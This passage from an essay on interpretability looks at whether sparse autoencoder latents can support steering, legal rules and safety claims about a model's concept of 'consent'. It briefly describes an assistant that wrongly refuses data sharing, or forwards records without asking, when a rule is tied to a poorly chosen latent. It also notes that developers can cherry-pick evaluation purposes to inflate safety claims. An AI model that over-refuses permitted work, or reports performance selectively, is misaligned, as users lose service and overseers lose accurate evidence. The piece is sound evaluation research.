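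Neither study tested the kind of steering that this developer wants. A model could score perfectly on including consent by mentioning it in every answer, the way Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge, and still forward the medical records without asking. The developer should measure how often the model asks for permission when it should, and how often it asks unnecessarily.

Researchers should also check what else changes when they steer a model with latents. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that increasing latents for refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but worsened its performance on several benchmarks, even for harmless inputs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for research than in products. They find it useful for checking labels, because if a latent labelled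 "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to come from a quirk of the posts they used.

### Tying a written rule to an internal variable

Regulators or developers might write a rule that refers to a model's internals, such as "The assistant may share personal data only when its consent feature is active." This rule would fail with the invented wide dictionary, because the latent labelled "consent" is never active on passages about data use. A separate latent is active on those instead. The assistant would refuse to share data when the user had agreed to it, and might share data when the user had agreed only to lend someone a car.

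One could rewrite the rule to mention the data-use latent. But the next version of the model will have different activations and need a new dictionary, which might divide consent differently. Even for the same model, a dictionary trained from another random seed might have no close counterpart to that latent.

The rule would also have to match the legal meaning of consent. Under EU data protection law, a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, however often the surrounding text uses the word. A latent trained on millions of cookie notices may well be active on that text anyway. The models in *The Generative Reasonable Person* likewise departed from legal doctrine toward popular opinion. So even if a latent tracked the model's own concept of consent perfectly, that concept might be the wrong one for the rule.

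Realism, if true, would be most useful here. Drink-driving laws can refer to a driver's blood alcohol concentration because different instruments measure the same quantity. Similarly, if every good method found the same consent variable in a model, a rule could refer to that variable without naming a method, though someone would still have to check that its content matched the law. For now, it is better for the rule to specify the outcome, such as that the assistant may share personal data only if the user has agreed to that use. A technical annex can then specify which latent or probe counts as evidence, and developers can retest it whenever the model changes.

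### What a claim should specify

A claim about behaviour, such as "the model correctly sorted 95 of these 100 passages", needs to describe the test but doesn't need to mention a dictionary. Claims about latents, such as "the model has one consent latent", "consent has split into three" and "the consent latent stayed off", have no clear meaning unless they specify the model, the layer and the dictionary, including its width and sparsity level. Giving the random seed or the exact release also helps. A claim that a latent is good enough must also state the purpose, the threshold for an alarm and the texts used in the test. A claim that a probe detects consent requires less detail, but must still specify the layer and the examples used to train the probe.

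The claim "We found no consent latent" needs all of these details, and even with them it is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The dictionary may be too narrow, or more specific latents may have absorbed the cases. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design has built-in assumptions that let it detect only some of the concepts in a model's activations. The latent may also exist under an unhelpful label. For one latent in Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia gives one label that mentions user consent and two that mention only cookies and data, so whether an auditor finds it by searching for "consent" depends on which language model wrote the label.

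Some invented probabilities show how little a failed search should change our minds. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a variable for consent. If it does, a search has a 60% chance of turning up a convincing latent. If it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance of finding one that looks right. After a failed search, the probability that the model has the variable is

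(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

The probability that the model has such a variable has fallen only from 50% to 33%. The model might have the concept without such a variable, so the probability that it understands consent should fall by less. The evidence against understanding would be much stronger if the model failed to sort simple cases however one phrased the question, and if probes trained on varied examples also failed at every layer.

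### Should a safety claim depend on a purpose?

A realist may object that whether a model will violate people's consent is a fact about the model, which doesn't change with an analyst's purposes. If a latent counts as "the" consent latent for a content moderator but not for a hospital, the meaning of the phrase seems to vary too much for a safety case to rely on it.

The best answer is that the purpose determines which question we ask, but not its answer. An engineer who certifies a bridge for cars but not for heavy lorries is reporting facts about the bridge. The broad latent in the invented example misses 70 of the 100 consent passages whoever is using it. The same counts can show that it is excellent for finding a few clear examples of consent and useless for catching every case. Defenders of real patterns and deflationists can both say this, since neither has to deny that a latent performs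 well or badly at a stated task.

The realist can reply that a test only covers the kinds of cases someone thought to include, while the most dangerous cases may be ones nobody foresaw. If we knew the variable the model uses for consent, we would have some reason to trust it in those cases too. This is a real advantage and a good reason to keep looking for such variables. But we would need evidence that we had found the right variable, and that evidence would also come from a limited number of tests. Until we have that evidence, a realist auditor has to rely on measured performance like everyone else.

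The objection does point to the practical danger that a company can choose its purpose after seeing the results. The company could truthfully say of the broad latent, "Our consent detector has a precision of 100%," which sounds impressive if the report leaves out the recall. It would be safer for someone other than the developer to choose the purpose and the test passages before anyone picks a latent, and to include settings the developer hadn't considered.
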